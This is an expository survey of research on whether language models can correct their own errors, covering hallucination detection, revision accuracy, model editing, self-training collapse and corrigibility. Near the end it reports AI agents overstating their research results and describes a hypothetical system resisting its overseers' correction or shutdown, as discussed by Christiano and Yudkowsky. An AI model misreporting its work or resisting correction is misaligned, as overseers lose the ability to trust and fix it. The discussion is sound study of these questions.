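*(Im)possibility of Automated Hallucination Detection in Large Language Models* (Karbasi, Sous and colleagues, 2025) examines whether a detector could learn from true statements alone. The detector receives true statements one at a time, can check which statements the model can produce, and must decide whether any of the model's statements are false. It succeeds if its verdict is always right from some point on.

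A detector can provably learn to spot a model's hallucinations from examples of true statements only if it could work out the complete set of true statements from those examples. Learning theorists have known since the 1960s that this is usually impossible. Suppose the statements are whole numbers, and either all of them are true or only those up to some unknown limit are. The model can produce every number, so it hallucinates if there is a limit. Any finite list of true examples fits both cases, so the detector can't be sure whether the model hallucinates.

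Now show the detector the number 1 again and again. If the limit is 1, the model hallucinates, so a successful detector must eventually report this. Once it does, show it the number 2 until it reports hallucination again, then 3, and so on. Every number eventually appears, so there is no limit and the model never hallucinates, yet the detector keeps reporting that it does. (The paper's own example, the multiples of an unknown number, is actually solvable, because the smallest number shown eventually reveals the answer.)

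The obstacle disappears if the detector also receives statements marked as false, because it then only has to check whether the model can produce any of them. Karbasi and colleagues prove that this method always works eventually, and they see the result as support for training with human feedback.

The proof puts no limit on how many labels the detector needs. It also concerns whether a model ever produces a falsehood, whereas a user wants to know whether a particular answer is false. Someone who already knows the truth has to supply the labels, which is hardest for the questions where people most want a warning.

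## Whether a model improves its answers by revising them

An error detector can flag answers that may be wrong, but it doesn't supply better ones. The simplest way to try to get a better answer is to ask the model to check its work and try again. This raises accuracy only if the model corrects more errors than it introduces.

### Repairs and damage

Chen, Qu and Wang (2026), in *The Calibration Floor*, write the change in accuracy as

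$$\text{gain}=(1-a)\cdot\text{TPR}\cdot r-a\cdot\text{FPR}\cdot d$$

Here *a* is the share of first answers that are right. The true positive rate (TPR) is the share of wrong answers that are revised, and the false positive rate (FPR) is the share of right answers that are revised. The repair rate *r* is the share of revised wrong answers that become right, and the damage rate *d* is the share of revised right answers that become wrong.

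Suppose a model answers 900 of 1,000 questions correctly and then revises every answer, so that TPR and FPR are both 1. If its repair rate r is 30% and its damage rate d is 5%, it repairs 30 answers and spoils 45, and its accuracy falls from 90% to 88.5%. It would need a repair rate of 45% to break even, nine times the damage rate, because it starts with nine times as many right answers as wrong ones. A model that starts at 50% accuracy becomes more accurate whenever r exceeds d.

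Revising only the doubtful answers helps. The error detector in the earlier example caught 80% of the errors and also flagged about 16% of the right answers. If the model revised only the flagged answers, with the same repair and damage rates, it would repair 24 errors and spoil about 7 right answers, raising its accuracy to 91.7%.

### Repeated rounds

If one round of revision helps, it seems natural to run more. When the model revises every answer in each round, accuracy changes according to

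$$a_{\text{next}}=a(1-d)+(1-a)\,r$$

If r and d stay the same from round to round, and they aren't both 100%, accuracy approaches

$$\frac{r}{r+d}$$

Repeated revision moves a model's accuracy towards the level at which each round spoils as many answers as it repairs. If each round corrects 30% of the wrong answers and spoils 5% of the right ones, that level is 86%. A model that starts at 60% accuracy rises towards 86%, and one that starts at 90% falls towards it. The error rate therefore approaches 14%, and it would approach zero only if revision never spoiled a right answer. Reducing the share of right answers spoiled from 5% to 1% would raise the accuracy limit to 97%.

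In practice, both rates probably fall from round to round, because the model tends to fix the easiest errors first and to lose the correct answers it was least sure of first. The prediction that accuracy levels off still fits what researchers have seen. In *Can Large Language Models Self-Correct in Medical Question Answering?* (2026), two versions of GPT-4o reconsidered their answers to medical questions up to ten times. Accuracy usually settled after a few rounds, though the smaller version's accuracy on one exam fluctuated without improving. *When Does In-Context Search Help?* (2026) reports more varied results on problems from a 2025 mathematics competition. Repeated reflection sometimes raised the success rate sharply, but in other cases it changed nothing or made things worse.

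### Gains that depended on the answer key

Several early papers reported large gains from self-correction. *Large Language Models Cannot Self-Correct Reasoning Yet* (Huang, Chen and colleagues, 2023) found that some of these gains came from the rule for when to stop. The experiments behind those gains let the model try again only when its answer didn't match the answer key. This sets the false positive rate (FPR) to zero, so the model never gets a chance to change a right answer to a wrong one.

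When Huang and colleagues used the same rule, GPT-3.5's accuracy on CommonSenseQA, a multiple-choice test, rose from 75.8% to 89.7%. Each question has only five options and the model had up to two more tries, so replacing each wrong answer with a random pick from the remaining options would have raised accuracy to about 88%.

Without the answer key, the models had to decide for themselves whether to keep an answer, and accuracy fell:

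| Model and test | First answer | After one round | After two rounds |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4, grade-school maths | 95.5% | 91.5% | 89.0% |
| GPT-3.5, grade-school maths | 75.9% | 75.1% | 74.7% |
| Llama 2, grade-school maths | 62.0% | 43.5% | 36.5% |
| GPT-4, CommonSenseQA | 82.0% | 79.5% | 80.0% |
| GPT-3.5, CommonSenseQA | 75.8% | 38.1% | 41.8% |

Huang and colleagues conclude that the models couldn't judge whether their own reasoning was correct. They suspect that GPT-3.5 did so badly on CommonSenseQA because the wrong options often look relevant and that a request to review the answer pushed the model towards one of them.

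Other gains from revision came from a poor first prompt. An earlier paper reported that revision raised the score on one writing task from 44% to 67%, but the feedback prompt contained fuller instructions than the first prompt. When Huang and colleagues included the fuller instructions from the start, the model scored 81.8% on its first attempt, and revision lowered this to 75.1%.

Kamoi and colleagues found both problems in other work on self-correction. They argue that a fair test must start from the best answer the model can give with the information available to it. Otherwise, revision can appear to help just because the experimenters handicapped the first answer. They make an exception for tasks whose answers split into parts that are easier to check separately. For instance, a model that has written a list of names can check them one at a time.

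### Errors in a model's own text

A model may leave an error uncorrected because it lacks the knowledge to correct it, or because nothing prompts it to use the knowledge it has. *Self-Correction Bench* (Tsui, 2025) separated these causes by placing the same error either in the user's message or in the model's own reply. In one example, the model was asked for 1 + 1 and the planted error was "The answer is 3." The model corrected the answer to 2 when the error was in the user's message, but ended its reply right after the error when it was in the model's own reply.

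Tsui calls the difference a blind spot and measures it as

$$\text{blind spot}=1-\frac{P(\text{right}\mid\text{error in the model's reply})}{P(\text{right}\mid\text{error in the user's message})}$$

A model's blind spot is the percentage by which its recovery rate drops when an error is in its own reply instead of a user's message. The blind spot averaged 64.5% across 14 open models without special training in reasoning. At that average, a model that recovers from 80% of the errors in users' messages would recover from only 28% of the same errors in its own replies. Adding the word "Wait" after the error reduced the blind spot by 89.3%.

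The likely cause of this blind spot is the training data. People who write example conversations for a model to imitate rarely make a mistake and then correct it. In several common collections of such conversations, the typical example contains no words like "Wait" or "Hold on". In two large collections of text from reasoning models, the typical example contains 30 such words in one and 170 in the other. When Tsui trained a small Llama model on 5,306 examples from one of these two collections, its blind spot shrank by 76%.

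These results don't show that adding "Wait" would let a model fix most of its mistakes. Every test item contained an error, so the experiment couldn't measure how often the word leads a model to abandon a right answer. Tsui also took errors that models had made on their own and presented them as someone else's. The models caught only 4.3% to 10.8% of these, so either they lacked the knowledge to catch the rest or something other than seeing the errors as their own stopped them.

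Chen, Su and colleagues (2026), in *The Self-Correction Illusion*, tested more directly whether the label on a false claim affects how often models point out the error. Chat software labels each piece of text as coming from the user, the model, a tool or a stored memory. The researchers planted a false claim, such as 5 × 16 = 96, in a model's reasoning and asked the model to audit that reasoning. In some runs they also repeated the exact claim under another label. This significantly increased how often models pointed out the error in 10 of 12 combinations of model and task. Llama 3.3 70B never pointed out the maths errors when they appeared only in its own reasoning, but it did so 87% of the time when the claim also appeared as a stored memory.

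Repeating the claim inside Qwen2.5-72B's own reasoning made little difference by itself. Warning the model that its reasoning might contain mistakes didn't work well either. The most effective of three warnings got it to point out 23% of the errors, compared with 70% for the memory label.

However, pointing out an error is not the same as getting the answer right. Chen, Su and colleagues found no significant change in the accuracy of final answers, partly because models often recalculated the right value without mentioning the wrong one. With only 30 tasks per combination, they could have missed a moderate improvement. They also kept only tasks on which the model had left the planted error uncorrected, so their figures don't show how common the problem is. Still, an explicit correction helps someone checking the model's reasoning for mistakes, even if the final answer stays the same.

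### Errors that survive in stronger models

The errors a more accurate model makes may be harder to fix. Li (2026), in *Decomposing LLM Self-Correction*, gave 500 of the harder grade-school maths problems to three older models and asked each to revise its wrong answers. DeepSeek-Chat, the most accurate, made 30 errors and corrected 5 of them (17%). GPT-3.5 corrected 45 of 168 (27%), and Claude 3 Haiku corrected 43 of 148 (29%).

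Li suggests that a strong model's remaining errors are "deeper". Most of GPT-3.5's errors were calculation mistakes, whereas most of DeepSeek's came from misreading the problem or reasoning badly. This evidence is weak because the models classified their own errors. The difference in repair rates is also uncertain, because DeepSeek's rate is based on only 30 errors and its true value could be anywhere from 6% to 35%.

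Another, simpler explanation is that a model that gets a problem right on some attempts and wrong on others will often repair an error just by solving the problem again. A stronger model makes few such errors, so more of its remaining errors are ones it repeats every time, like the clustered errors in *Humanity's First Exam*. Claude 3 Haiku's results fit this explanation. When asked, it recognised only 10% of its wrong answers as wrong, yet it repaired 29%.

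Li didn't ask the models to revise their right answers, so the study doesn't measure how often revision would have spoiled them. DeepSeek had 470 right answers and repaired 5 wrong ones, so revising every answer would have lowered its accuracy if that spoiled more than about 1% of the right ones. GPT-3.5 could have spoiled up to 13.6% of its right answers without losing accuracy.

### Tasks where checking is easier than solving

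The early negative results came mostly from tasks where checking an answer is about as hard as finding it. *When Does Intrinsic Self-Correction Help?* (Stav, Berlowitz and colleagues, 2026) included a task where checking is much easier, Boolean satisfiability (SAT). Solving a SAT problem means finding a set of true-or-false values that makes every clause of a logical formula true. This can be extremely hard, but checking a proposed set only requires going through the clauses one by one.

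The table gives each model's accuracy before and after one round of revision on SAT and on the text-only multiple-choice questions from *Humanity's Last Exam*, a test of expert knowledge and reasoning. The repair and damage rates are calculated from the published counts. Gemini Pro is Gemini 3 Pro Preview on SAT and the older Gemini 2.5 Pro on *Humanity's Last Exam*.

| Model | SAT accuracy | SAT repair rate | SAT damage rate | Exam accuracy | Exam repair rate | Exam damage rate |
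|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral Large | 34.6% → 65.0% | 50% | 6% | 9.5% → 12.5% | 10% | 63% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 75.6% → 93.6% | 74% | 0% | 11.0% → 13.5% | 12% | 77% |
| DeepSeek V3.1 | 78.6% → 92.7% | 68% | 0.5% | 13.5% → 20.0% | 17% | 63% |
| Gemini 3.1 Flash Lite | 60.7% → 82.9% | 58% | 0.7% | 16.5% → 23.5% | 19% | 52% |
| Gemini Pro | 97.0% → 100% | 100% | 0% | 34.2% → 35.4% | 16% | 27% |

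On SAT, every model corrected itself without outside help, improving significantly and almost never changing a right answer to a wrong one. On the exam, the gains were much smaller, and only DeepSeek's and Gemini Flash Lite's were statistically significant.

In the formula for repeated rounds, Mistral's rates on SAT give a limit of about 89%, far above its score of 65% after one round. Gemini 2.5 Pro's rates on the exam give a limit of about 37%, less than two points above its score after one round. Both limits are extrapolations, since Stav and colleagues ran only one round and the rates would probably change in later ones.

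Some of the correct answers that the model changed to wrong ones on the exam may have been lucky guesses. Suppose a model ignores its first answer and guesses again, with a probability p of being right. It then repairs a fraction p of its wrong answers and damages a fraction 1 − p of its right ones, so the two rates add up to 100%. Claude Haiku's rates on the exam add up to about 90%, which is close to the 100% expected from guessing again. Revision can't help much when a model doesn't know the answer and can't check one.

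Stav and colleagues found a similar pattern in BBEH, a set of difficult reasoning problems, where revision helped more on subtasks whose answers two AI judges had rated as easier to check. In Codenames, a word game with no single correct clue, Claude Haiku replaced its first clue in about 99% of turns, and its average score fell from 0.99 to 0.89.

*When Should LLMs Trust Their Own Revisions?* (Zhang, 2026) is the broadest comparison, covering 29 open-weight models. Revision lowered the accuracy of 20 of the 28 models tested on BoolQ, a set of yes-or-no questions about passages. It lowered the accuracy of 10 of 28 on grade-school maths and 9 of 26 on questions about cause and correlation.

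When a model changes its answer to a yes-or-no question, it either corrects a wrong answer or spoils a right one. Llama 3.1 70B changed 35% of its wrong answers on BoolQ and only 5.4% of its right ones, so it could partly distinguish the two. But it had started with more than eight right answers for every wrong one, so it corrected 122 answers, spoiled 159 and lost 1.1 points of accuracy.

The wording of the request to revise also affects accuracy. Zhang tested 11 models on BoolQ with five versions of the request, ranging from a strong push to keep the first answer to a strong push to change it. All five lowered average accuracy, and a neutral request to double-check lowered it least. Pushing models to change their answers introduced more errors than it corrected.

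Revising its answers raised Llama 3.1 8B's accuracy on grade-school maths from 17.4% to 43.0%, one of the largest gains Zhang reports, although the model also changed 19% of its right answers to wrong ones. It normally solves more than 80% of such problems when it writes out its working, so its first attempts were far below its best. By Kamoi and colleagues' standard, this isn't a fair test of self-correction.

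### Answers that the grader could not read

A grading program marks an answer wrong if the model runs out of tokens or uses a format the program can't read, even if the reasoning was sound. A second attempt gives the model another chance to finish its answer in a readable format, so the score can rise when the reasoning hasn't improved.

Chen, Qu and Wang separate these effects by splitting the change in accuracy into three parts:

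$$\text{gain}=\text{content}+\text{recovered}-\text{lost}$$

The content part is the change on questions where the program could read both answers. The recovered part is the share of questions where the first answer was unreadable and the second was right. The lost part is the share where the first answer was right and the second was unreadable.

The analysis covered 29 combinations of model, task and prompt, using small and medium-sized models. Revision raised the accuracy of Qwen3.5-9B on the MMLU exam by 14.5 points, the largest gain of the 29. Only 0.7 points came from changes in the content of its answers, while 13.8 came from answers that had become readable.

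However, a model might change its answer and fix its formatting at the same time. To test for this, the researchers went back to the text of both the first attempt and the revision and forced a readable answer out of each, for example by allowing only option letters as the next token. In the eight combinations with the most unreadable answers, this closed a median of 71% of the gap between the total gain and the content part. Qwen3.5-9B's gain on MMLU shrank from 14.5 points to 5.3. Most of the apparent correction was therefore recovered formatting, but some of the rest may have been real.

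The pattern was even stronger in two much larger models, Tencent's Hy3 and Nvidia's Nemotron 3 Ultra. Their accuracy rose by 8 to 27.5 points in five tests, and the content part was zero each time. This evidence is more tentative because 22% to 49% of their first answers were unreadable and the content part excludes those questions.

There were exceptions. On TriviaQA, a set of short factual questions, revision improved the content of Qwen3.5-4B's answers by 3 points. The smallest models, with 0.8 billion and 2 billion weights, changed their readable answers much more often, and this lowered their accuracy in five of six tests.

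Formatting can also make revision look harmful. Revision seemed to lower Qwen3.5-2B's score on grade-school maths by 21.3 points when the prompts often led the model to run out of tokens, but the drop was 1.7 points with better prompts and a higher token limit. Gains and losses in older studies are therefore hard to interpret unless the researchers reported how many answers their grader couldn't parse.

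### Training a model to revise

Developers can also train a model to revise well. One method is to pair wrong answers with corrected versions and train the model to turn one into the other. *Training Language Models to Self-Correct via Reinforcement Learning* (2024) found that this worked for repairing a fixed set of faulty programs, but made the model worse at revising its own code. The training pairs may not contain the kinds of mistakes the trained model makes, and they include no examples of leaving a right answer unchanged.

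The paper's own method, SCoRe, uses reinforcement learning, in which a model makes many attempts and training makes the successful ones more likely. The model answers a problem, revises its answer, and is rewarded if the revision is right. If that were the only reward, the model could learn to give its best answer first and then repeat it, instead of learning to correct mistakes. SCoRe therefore adds a bonus for turning a wrong answer into a right one and a penalty for the reverse.

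On a set of competition maths problems, the trained model's revisions raised its accuracy by 4.4 points. It corrected 14.5% of its wrong answers, up from 9.5% before training, and the share of answers it changed from right to wrong fell from 15.8% to 1.4%. Most of the improvement in revision therefore came from learning not to change correct answers, which is consistent with the accounting formula for a model that already gets more than half its answers right.

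A model trained this way needs no outside information to revise an answer, so its revisions count as intrinsic self-correction. But the training relied on outside information, because a grader with the right answers had to score the attempts.

### Checking before the answer

Reasoning models do most of their checking before they answer, in written reasoning that often runs to thousands of tokens. In training, a grader typically rewards them only for the final answer, so if rechecking a calculation or dropping a bad approach tends to lead to right answers, they learn to do it more often. The accuracy of the first answer users see therefore already includes the effect of these corrections.

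This training seems to remove much of the blind spot. Tsui found that reasoning models recovered from errors in their own text almost as often as from errors in a user's message, and sometimes more often. However, most of their checking does not lead to any change.

*First Try Matters* (Kang, Deng and colleagues, 2025) studied eight reasoning models on five sets of maths problems, comparing the first possible answer in a model's reasoning with its final answer. The models generated 16.8% to 47.8% of their tokens after reaching the first answer, but this raised accuracy by only 1.4 to 3.5 percentage points. More than 90% of the time, a model's next answer either repeated the previous one or differed without changing whether it was correct.

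Training models on solutions that recheck their answers still helps, mostly by improving their first answers. Kang and colleagues trained copies of two models on solutions that stopped at the first possible answer, and other copies on the same total amount of text from solutions that continued until the sixth. The copies that saw more rechecking scored about 4 points higher, with 3.75 points coming from better first answers and only 0.3 from later corrections. The researchers suggest that the longer solutions help by showing several ways to reach the same result.

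Long, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *Self-Verification Dilemma*, studied checks throughout the reasoning, including those made before any answer appears. They used GPT-5 to classify each step in solutions by four reasoning models. About a third of the steps were reflections, such as reconsidering an approach or rechecking a result. Between 85% and 95% of the rechecks only confirmed the earlier result. The models also reflected more on easier problems, where there was less to correct. When Long and colleagues interrupted rechecks of a kind that had rarely found errors before, the models used up to 20.3% fewer tokens with about the same accuracy.

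Checking is still useful. If a solution contains 20 rechecks and 10% of them find an error, the model corrects two errors per solution, and either one might have ruined the answer. Kang and colleagues' figures leave out all corrections made before the first possible answer, so they understate what checking contributes. *ReasoningFlow* (2026) examined steps that a model had explicitly corrected during its reasoning. The original steps were right 64% of the time and led to a right final answer 5% of the time, while the corrected versions were right 84% of the time and led to a right final answer 20% of the time. But most of the steps the model chose to correct had already been right.

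Asking a reasoning model to revise its answers may add little. In Zhang's results, Phi-4-reasoning-plus solved 1,220 of 1,319 grade-school maths problems at first and 1,216 after revision. It corrected 27% of its wrong answers (27 of 99) and spoiled only 2.5% of its right ones (31 of 1,220), but it had so many more right answers that the losses cancelled out the gains. About half of its first attempts had reached the token limit before the reasoning was complete, so this wasn't a test of the model at its best.

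## Repairing the weights, and faults in the standard of correctness

A model that corrects a mistake in one conversation can make it again in the next unless someone changes its weights. Developers can train the network further on its failures or directly calculate a change to the weights. Either way, someone must first specify the correct output, and if they specify the wrong one, the repair introduces a fault.

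### Training on the failures

The most thorough repair is to add the failed inputs, correctly labelled, to the original training data and train the network again. Sotoudeh and Thakur (2021), in *Provable Repair of Deep Neural Networks*, explain that developers often can't do this because retraining can take days or weeks, even for a small image classifier, and the original data may be private or lost. The retrained network may also have new errors. Fine-tuning takes less computation because it continues training on a small set of examples that includes the failures. But the network may forget some of what it learned before, because little in that set preserves it.

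Sotoudeh and Thakur measured forgetting in an image classifier with 727,626 weights, restricted to nine ImageNet categories. It correctly classified 93.6% of ordinary photographs but only 18.6% of a set of 752 that networks often get wrong, such as a fox squirrel that it labelled a sea lion with 99% confidence. Fine-tuning the classifier until it got all 752 right lowered its accuracy on ordinary photographs by 13.4 or 15.4 percentage points, depending on the settings. Changing only one layer and stopping early avoided that loss, but accuracy on the difficult photographs never rose above 19.4%.

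Fine-tuning doesn't guarantee how a network will behave on inputs that weren't used in the fine-tuning. If fine-tuning fails, the developer doesn't know whether a repair is impossible or whether different settings would have worked.

Adversarial training makes the search for failures part of the training itself. At each step, an attack looks for the small change to a training image that raises the loss most, and the algorithm then adjusts the weights θ to lower the loss on the altered image:

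$$\min_\theta\ \mathbb{E}_{(x,y)}\Big[\max_{d(x,x')\le\varepsilon}\text{loss}(\theta;x',y)\Big]$$

The attack used in training only approximates the inner maximum, so a better attack may still succeed, and the training targets only changes smaller than ε. Adversarial training also lowers accuracy on ordinary images, as Bunzel's comparison of defended and undefended networks showed.

### Repair with a proof

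An exact repair is difficult to calculate because each weight in a ReLU network helps determine both which later units output zero and how large the other units' outputs are. Sotoudeh and Thakur separate these effects by keeping two copies of the network. One stays unchanged and only determines which units output zero. The other uses those settings to calculate the network's output. If the repair changes a single layer of the second copy, the output changes in direct proportion to the change in that layer's weights.

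One of their examples is a tiny network that outputs −0.5 for the input 0.5 and −1 for the input 1.5. The specification requires an output between −1 and −0.8 for the first input and between −0.2 and 0 for the second. If a, b and c are the changes to three weights in one layer, the new outputs are

$$N'(0.5)=-0.5-0.5a,\qquad N'(1.5)=-1-1.5a+1.5b+c$$

The smallest total change that works is a = 0.6, b ≈ 1.13 and c = 0, which gives outputs of −0.8 and −0.2. Larger networks have many more unknowns, but the requirements are still linear inequalities, which standard software can solve.

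The result is either a network that is right on every listed input, with the smallest possible change to the chosen layer, or a proof that no change to that layer would work. For ReLU networks, the list can be infinite, because the network is linear on each of many small regions and checking the corners of a region covers everything inside it. Sotoudeh and Thakur used this method to repair a digit classifier for every amount of fog between a clear image and a foggy one.

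The proof covers only the listed inputs, so the side effects on other inputs still have to be measured. For the 752 photographs, the method found repairs in seven of ten layers, proved that two others had none, and ran out of time on the last. The best repair lowered accuracy on ordinary photographs by 5.3 points, less than half the drop caused by fine-tuning. On one of the aircraft collision networks, the method corrected 5,176 of 5,466 failures that were not on the list. It made none of 5,466 correct answers wrong, while fine-tuning made 650 wrong.

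Provable repair compared less well with fine-tuning on the foggy digits. The best fine-tuning run raised accuracy on new foggy images by 60 points and lost 3.2 points on clear ones. Provable repair gained 43 points and lost 2.4 when applied to one layer, and gained 46 and lost 5.9 when applied to another. The smallest change to the weights therefore does not always generalise best. However, another fine-tuning run lost 31 points, so fine-tuning requires a search for good settings, which provable repair avoids. All of these networks are tiny by current standards, and provable repair needs exact requirements, which chatbot developers mostly lack.

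### Editing a single fact

If a model has stored a wrong fact, a developer might hope to change only that fact. *Locating and Editing Factual Associations in GPT* (Meng, Bau and colleagues, 2022) introduced a method for this called Rank-One Model Editing (ROME).

"Locating and Editing Factual Associations in GPT" first looks for the place where a model recalls a fact. The researchers gave GPT-2 XL, a model with 1.5 billion weights, prompts such as "The Space Needle is in downtown" and recorded its internal states. They then added random noise to the numbers representing "Space Needle" and ran the model again, which usually made the right answer less likely. Finally, they repeated the noisy run with one internal state restored from the clean run. Over 1,000 facts, noise lowered the probability of the right answer by an average of 18.6 percentage points. Restoring a single state in layer 15,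 at the last token of the subject's name, raised it by an average of 8.7 points. Further tests pointed to the feed-forward part of the middle layers, which processes each token separately.

ROME treats one matrix W in that part of a layer as a lookup table. A list of numbers that represents the subject, called the key, goes in, and what the model recalls about the subject, called the value, comes out. Moving the Space Needle to Paris takes three steps:

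1. Run the model on short random texts that end in "Space Needle" and average the numbers that enter W at the last token. This average is the key k\*.
2. Search for a value v\* that makes the model continue the prompt with "Paris" but hardly changes how it continues "Space Needle is a".
3. Change W so that k\* produces v\*:

$$\hat W=W+\frac{(v_*-Wk_*)\,(C^{-1}k_*)^{\top}}{(C^{-1}k_*)^{\top}k_*}$$

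C summarises the keys that occur in a sample of Wikipedia text. For any other key k, the output moves by the same correction multiplied by

$$\frac{k_*^{\top}C^{-1}k}{k_*^{\top}C^{-1}k_*}$$

Without C, this is the overlap that spread the leap-year correction to other years. Including C reduces the disturbance to keys common in ordinary text, but a subject whose key resembles the Space Needle's will still move a little.

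Meng and colleagues tested this by inserting 7,500 false facts, one at a time. The table shows how often the edited model gave the new answer a higher probability than the original, how often it did so when the prompt was reworded, and how often it still gave the right answer the higher probability for similar subjects, whose answers should not have changed.

| Method | New fact | Reworded | Similar subjects still right |
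|---|---|---|---|
| No edit | 22.2% | 24.7% | 78.1% |
| Fine-tuning one layer | 100% | 87.9% | 40.4% |
| Fine-tuning with limited changes | 99.1% | 48.7% | 70.3% |
| ROME | 100% | 96.4% | 75.4% |

ROME comes closest to a clean edit, but even its successful edits have flaws. Each edit works in only one direction, so a model edited to place the Space Needle in another city may still name it when asked for Seattle's landmark. After an edit that changed the physicist Pierre Curie's field to medicine, the model wrote that he had invented the first vaccine. Human judges also found ROME's text somewhat less fluent than text from the limited fine-tuning. Meng and colleagues present the method as a research tool, not a practical way to maintain a model.

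A successful edit doesn't prove that the fact was stored in the edited layer. *Does Localization Inform Editing?* (2023) found that the place where tracing locates a fact is a poor guide to where an edit will work best.

Early tests of editing fed edited models the right answer token by token. In *The Mirage of Model Editing* (2025), Yang and colleagues instead made the models write out their answers unaided. The success rate fell from 96.8% to 38.5%, and the methods failed badly after 1,000 edits in a row. Editing may still be useful for an isolated correction, but it looks unsuitable for keeping a model's knowledge up to date.

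Meng and colleagues tested ROME with false facts, which it inserted without difficulty. *CounterMoral* (2026) applies ROME and similar methods to a model's moral judgements. The same procedure can correct a model or corrupt it, so the developer has to know which a given edit will do.

### When the model supplies the corrections

A model could also supply the corrections itself. In the usual scheme, it writes many answers to each question, judges them, and then trains on the ones it accepted. Song, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *Mind the Gap*, measure what this can achieve with a quantity called the generation-verification gap:

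$$\text{gap}(f)=J\big(f[w]\big)-J(f)$$

J(f) is the average quality of model f's answers, and J(f[w]) is the average quality after the model filters or reweights them by its own scores. Suppose a model answers a question 1,000 times and is right 600 times. If it accepts 90% of the right answers and 50% of the wrong ones, it keeps 540 right answers and 200 wrong ones. Accuracy rises from 60% to 73%, so the gap between J(f) and J(f[w]) is 13 points. If the model accepted right and wrong answers at the same rate, the gap would be zero, however many answers it wrote.

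Training on the accepted answers can at best teach the model to match their quality. Any further improvement must come from something else, often formatting. In one of Song and colleagues' experiments, two models improved beyond this limit because training had taught them to put their answers where the grader looked for them.

The size of the gap depends on the task. On 3,610 factual questions, it was below one point for every Qwen-2 model tested, including one with 72 billion weights that answered 41% correctly. Song and colleagues suggest that a model needs the same knowledge to recognise a fact as to recall it. A model therefore can't recover a missing birthday by grading its own guesses. On small sudoku puzzles, which are easier to check than to solve, filtering raised the same 72-billion-weight model's accuracy from 8.8% to 25.8%. The smaller Qwen-2 models gained nothing because they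 couldn't carry out even this easier check.

Repeating the process soon stops working. On grade-school maths, the gap fell almost to zero within two or three rounds, and larger models didn't last noticeably longer. The answers also became less varied. After several rounds, a model was more likely to find a right answer within a few attempts but less likely to find one within many. It had probably rejected its rare right answers to some hard questions and trained on wrong ones.

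These experiments used base models from 2024 or earlier, with one judgement per answer, so the figures won't carry over to current models. The underlying limit should still apply, because filtering adds no outside information about which answers are right. The limit does not apply to training with an answer key, the usual method for reasoning models.

### Collapse and the value of real data

Training a model on its own unfiltered output can make it worse. In *AI models collapse when trained on recursively generated data*, Shumailov and colleagues (2024) fine-tuned a small language model on Wikipedia articles, had it write a replacement for the whole dataset, trained the next model on that replacement, and repeated the process. By the ninth generation, the model responded to a prompt about medieval church architecture with a list of jackrabbits with tails of various colours.

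Rare facts disappear first. Suppose one of 1,000 training documents mentions a certain fact, and a model that reproduces the frequencies perfectly writes 1,000 new documents. The chance that none of them mentions the fact is

$$0.999^{1000}\approx 37\%$$

Once the fact is gone, no later generation can recover it. After ten generations, the chance that it has disappeared is about 84%, even if every model copies its data perfectly. Real models also add their own mistakes.

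The main reply is that developers don't throw away their real data. Shumailov and colleagues themselves found only minor damage when they kept a random 10% of it in each generation. Gerstgrasser and colleagues (2024), in *Is Model Collapse Inevitable?*, compared replacing the data with adding to it. In a simple regression problem where the first model's error is c, replacing the data in every generation gives the nth model an error of nc. If each generation's output instead joins a growing pile that includes the original data, the error stays below

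$$c\left(1+\frac14+\frac19+\cdots\right)=\frac{\pi^2}{6}\,c\approx1.64\,c$$

Ten generations therefore multiply the error by 10 in one case and by less than 1.64 in the other. Experiments with language models fitted this pattern.

A bounded error rules out runaway decline, but the error can still be larger than necessary. Dohmatob and colleagues show in *Strong Model Collapse* (2024) that, in simplified models, even 1% of synthetic data can stop the error from falling as the dataset grows. Filtering is another defence. Song and colleagues cite earlier work in which a reliable verifier prevented the decline, but a model can protect itself this way only on tasks where its generation-verification gap is above zero.

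### Models that invent training methods

In a more ambitious form of self-correction, AI systems would design better ways to train their successors. *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?* (Owen and Bye, 2026) reports an early test of this by the research group Epoch AI. Agents had to invent a training method as good as one that people had recently published and that the agents' models had not seen. The human method, Self-Distillation Policy Optimization, is itself a form of self-correction, in which a model learns from its own previous mistakes.

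The agents ran experiments costing thousands of dollars in computing time. Among the models that had not already been exposed to the human method, GPT-5.6 Sol did best, achieving 15% of that method's gain, while Claude Fable 5 achieved 2%. Two newer models that had already been exposed to the method did better but still didn't fully solve the task.

The agents' write-ups also overstated their results. This matters more for self-improvement than the low scores do. A laboratory that let such agents choose the next training method based on their own reports would adopt changes that didn't work, and the error would pass into the next model.

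One unsuccessful test is weak evidence about what AI can do in general. *AI agents can't yet do open-ended AI research* reports that agents now make progress on research tasks whose success is easy to verify, though its two case studies of open-ended research went badly. Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) use a broader set of evaluations in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* and find that the relevant abilities are growing fast and becoming harder to measure. The 15% figure may therefore soon be out of date. Even with better experiments, the results would still need to be reported honestly.

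### Errors in the goal

All these repairs assume that the standard of correctness is right. A system with the wrong goal will not count that goal as an error, because it judges its work by the goal. It may also resist correction, because a system with a different goal would do worse by its current standard. Suppose a clinic's scheduling system aims to book as many appointments as possible, but the staff want patients to get the care they need. A more capable version would book more appointments, but it would have no reason to change its aim and some reason to stop the staff from changing it.

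In his 2017 essay *Corrigibility*, the AI researcher Paul Christiano argued that a different kind of system would correct itself. He calls a system corrigible if it helps people find out whether they built it properly, fix its mistakes, stay informed and remain in control. Such a system tries to do what its overseer would want rather than pursue a fixed goal, and that includes becoming the kind of system the overseer would want. Overseers would generally prefer a more corrigible system, so even a roughly corrigible one has a reason to help make itself more corrigible. For example, a roughly corrigible scheduling system might report too little at first. If it realised that the staff would want fuller reports, it would start giving them, and the staff could then notice its other faults more easily.

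Christiano concludes that designers need to land somewhere in a broad "basin of attraction", the region from which a system moves towards acceptable behaviour, rather than hit a tiny target. In the simplest model, each round of correction multiplies the remaining error by some factor. After ten rounds, a factor of 0.8 leaves about 11% of the error, while a factor of 1.1 increases it to 2.6 times its original size. Nobody has measured the factor, and the dispute is about whether it is below 1.

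Eliezer Yudkowsky, who expects advanced AI to be extremely dangerous, argues in *AGI Ruin* (2022) that corrigibility conflicts with goal-directed reasoning. A system that people switch off or alter will achieve less of almost any goal, so a capable planner tends to avoid both. He adds that his institute tried and failed to find a coherent formula for an agent that would let people shut it down without actively seeking to be shut down. Christiano's argument is about systems that lack a fixed goal of their own, so the two partly disagree about whether training can produce a highly capable system of that kind.

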